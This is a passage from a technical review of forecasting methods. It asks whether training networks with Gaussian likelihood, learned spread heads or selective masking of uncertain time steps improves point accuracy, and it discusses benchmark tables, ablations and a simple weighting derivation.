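|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer ETTm1 | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.367 |
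| Transformer ETTm2 | 0.205 | 0.288 | 0.207 |
| Transformer ETTh1 | 0.397 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| Transformer ETTh2 | 0.252 | 0.371 | 0.223 |
| Electricity use | 0.116 | 0.164 | 0.111 |
| Traffic | 0.266 | 0.253 | 0.236 |
| Weather | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| Exchange rates | 0.072 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Influenza | 0.147 | 0.287 | 0.155 |

VolDy-VAE was about 2% more accurate than the single-output PatchTST on average, winning on five datasets and losing on four. PatchTST with a Gaussian head was less accurate than the single-output version on eight of the nine, often by 40% or more. Differences in code and tuning between the two studies could explain part of that gap. But PatchTST also failed with density heads in *Heads, Not Backbones*, so it may be an unusually poor choice for a Gaussian-head baseline.

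The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' test of adding their spread head to PatchTST. NMAE fell in all 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. They say the original PatchTST had a standard MSE head, but its scores are identical to those of the Gaussian-head version in their main table. Whichever head the original had, PatchTST with the spread head was still less accurate than Zhang and colleagues' single-output version in 11 of the 12 cases.

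An ablation of VolDy-VAE gives a better comparison because it replaces the likelihood with MSE and keeps the rest of the model. On the electricity-use data, the MSE version did far worse, with an NMAE between 0.362 and 0.370 at every horizon, compared with 0.089 to 0.111 for the full model. It scored almost the same as a version that Wang and colleagues trained only to reconstruct the past, so it had apparently not learned to forecast.

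One possible reason is the penalty that keeps the model's latent variables close to a standard normal distribution. The NLL divides squared errors by $2\sigma^2$, so a spread of 0.3 multiplies them by 5.6. Under plain MSE, the same penalty is 5.6 times as strong relative to the errors, which could stop the latent variables from carrying useful information. Unless the penalty was retuned for the MSE version, the ablation changed the penalty's relative strength as well as the treatment of uncertainty.

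The results on ETTh1 are more plausible. A separate test on the same data replaced the recurrent spread head with an ordinary one, so we can separate the gain from learning the spread from the gain from making the head recurrent.

| Horizon | NMAE, trained on MSE | NLL, ordinary spread head | NLL, recurrent spread head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.364 | 0.350 | 0.328 |
| 192 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.365 |
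| 336 | 0.409 | 0.401 | 0.384 |
| 720 | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.389 |

Learning a spread with an ordinary head reduced the error by 2% to 4%, and the recurrent head reduced it by another 4% to 6%. The recurrent head also gave better-calibrated intervals on these data, so more accurate spreads went together with more accurate means. This fits the theory, since inverse-variance weights are more accurate when the variances are. However, the mean and spread heads share latent variables, so the recurrent head could also have improved the means by changing those variables.

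The 2% to 4% gain from the first step may not come entirely from modelling uncertainty. Forecasting the median minimises expected NMAE, while training on MSE moves a network's forecasts toward the mean. A likelihood that gives less weight to foreseeable large errors may move the forecast toward the median. Comparing the models on MSE, or against a version trained on MAE, would separate the two effects.

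### Dropping uncertain steps from training

If noisy steps harm the mean, leaving them out of training should help too. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests a method that does this with ordinary point forecasters. The network trains on MSE, but two masks remove some of the steps:

1. The uncertainty mask uses the fact that training windows overlap, so the network predicts each date many times from different origins. It removes the dates whose errors vary most across these predictions.
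2. The anomaly mask compares the network's error at each step with that of a simple linear model trained beforehand. It removes the steps where the network's error exceeds the simple model's by least, on the theory that little is left to learn there.

The method improved forecasts for all 192 combinations of six networks, eight datasets and four horizons. The average reduction in MSE was 37.4% for Informer, an older transformer that overfits easily, 8.4% for TimesNet and 6.5% for iTransformer. With iTransformer, the uncertainty mask alone reduced MSE by 6% on ETTh1 and by 3% on both ETTm2 and electricity use. Removing the same share of time steps at random didn't help.

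These results support part of the argument. They show that giving every step equal weight isn't always best for point accuracy, and that unequal weights help most with networks that overfit. On ETTh1, iTransformer's test error started to rise after the third pass through the training data, and the masks prevented this.

But the uncertainty mask measures how much the forecasts for a date disagree with each other, which is different from a learned spread. All the errors for one date involve the same outcome, so they differ only if the forecasts do. If five forecasts for a date are all 10 and the outcome is 30, the errors are all 20 and their spread is zero, so the mask keeps the date. Forecasts may disagree more in volatile periods, so the two measures could be related, but nobody has compared them. The default settings don't use the uncertainty mask on exchange rates, where one might expect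 changing volatility to matter most.

The method can also fail in the same way as the NLL. On an artificial series with no noise, removing the 10% most uncertain dates raised iTransformer's MSE from 0.030 to 0.157, while its MAE hardly changed. This mask presumably removed dates that were hard to learn but perfectly predictable, which left the network with a few very large errors. The anomaly mask had almost no effect on this series.

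### Why the results have opposite signs

The previous section's example of a model that can output only one centre shows how gains and losses can come from the same weights. Let the mean on volatile dates be $d$ instead of 1, and leave the standard deviations at 1 and 3. With $n$ observations, inverse-variance weighting reduces the error from estimating the centre from $5/n$ to $1.8/n$. It also moves the centre from $0.5d$ to about $0.1d$, which adds $0.16d^2$ to the MSE. The weighting therefore helps only if

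$$\frac{3.2}{n} > 0.16\,d^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n < \frac{20}{d^2}.$$

This means fewer than 20 observations if $d=1$ and fewer than 2,000 if $d=0.1$. More data reduces the benefit of weighting but not the harm from a poor fit. With an exponent of 0.5, the limit rises to $44/d^2$, so the milder weights help over a wider range of sample sizes.

Among the differences between the studies, the loss is perhaps the most promising explanation for their mixed results. The clearest failures used the ordinary Gaussian NLL, while Halo used milder weights. Milder weights also slightly outperformed squared error in Seitzer and colleagues' robot-arm task, but they did worse than squared error on concrete strength and yacht resistance, so they aren't sufficient. If VolDy-VAE's gains on ETTh1 are real, milder weights aren't always necessary either, because that model used the ordinary NLL.

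The amount of noise could explain the extreme cases, because the sine curve and the naval and yacht data had almost no noise that could distort the estimated mean. Electricity prices are much harder to predict. But if Halo's errors are in units of each series' variance, as is usual on such benchmarks, the amount of noise can't be the whole explanation, because the MSE for PJM, about 0.085, is close to those for concrete strength and Boston house prices, where the NLL did much worse than squared error.

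Cataldo suggests that learning the spread improves the point forecast when the noise changes over time, as it does in electricity prices. The sine curve result is consistent with this, because the noise was constant and correct weights would all have been equal. But changing noise isn't enough by itself. Financial volatility changes a great deal, yet the Gaussian head in *Heads, Not Backbones* was less accurate than the point head on all five financial series. For returns, this may be because the mean is nearly unpredictable, which leaves little for better weights to improve.

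Network size is a weaker explanation. Cataldo notes that the models in Stirn and colleagues' study were much smaller than Halo's. But within Halo, the single-layer CrossLinear gained more than TimeXer. In theory, the effect on point accuracy depends on whether the network can fit the means of both quiet and noisy cases, and a small network can do that if the means are simple.

Dataset size alone would predict the opposite of these results. The Boston and yacht data contain only a few hundred cases, so weighting should have helped a lot, yet accuracy fell. Halo's models had years of hourly prices, but neighbouring windows overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent windows would, and the networks have many more parameters to estimate. Nobody has trained the same forecaster on increasing amounts of one series to see whether the gain shrinks or turns into a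 loss.

How the effect varies with the forecast horizon is also untested. If likelihood training favours the early steps, as the previous section suggested, it should improve point accuracy there and reduce it at later steps. The results for monthly stock returns in *Heads, Not Backbones* follow this pattern, but the differences were tiny. In VolDy-VAE's ablation on ETTh1, the gain was 10% for 96-step forecasts and about 6% for longer ones. Halo's results are averages over the whole forecast, so accuracy could have fallen at the later hours of the day even where the average improved.

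Running Halo's two-network version with exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1 would test the weighting explanation. An exponent of 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and an exponent of 1 gives every case equal weight. If the gain disappeared at 1, and 0 did worse than 0.5, this would support mild weighting as the cause. If the gain remained at 1, it would have to come from something else, such as the choice of settings or when training stopped.
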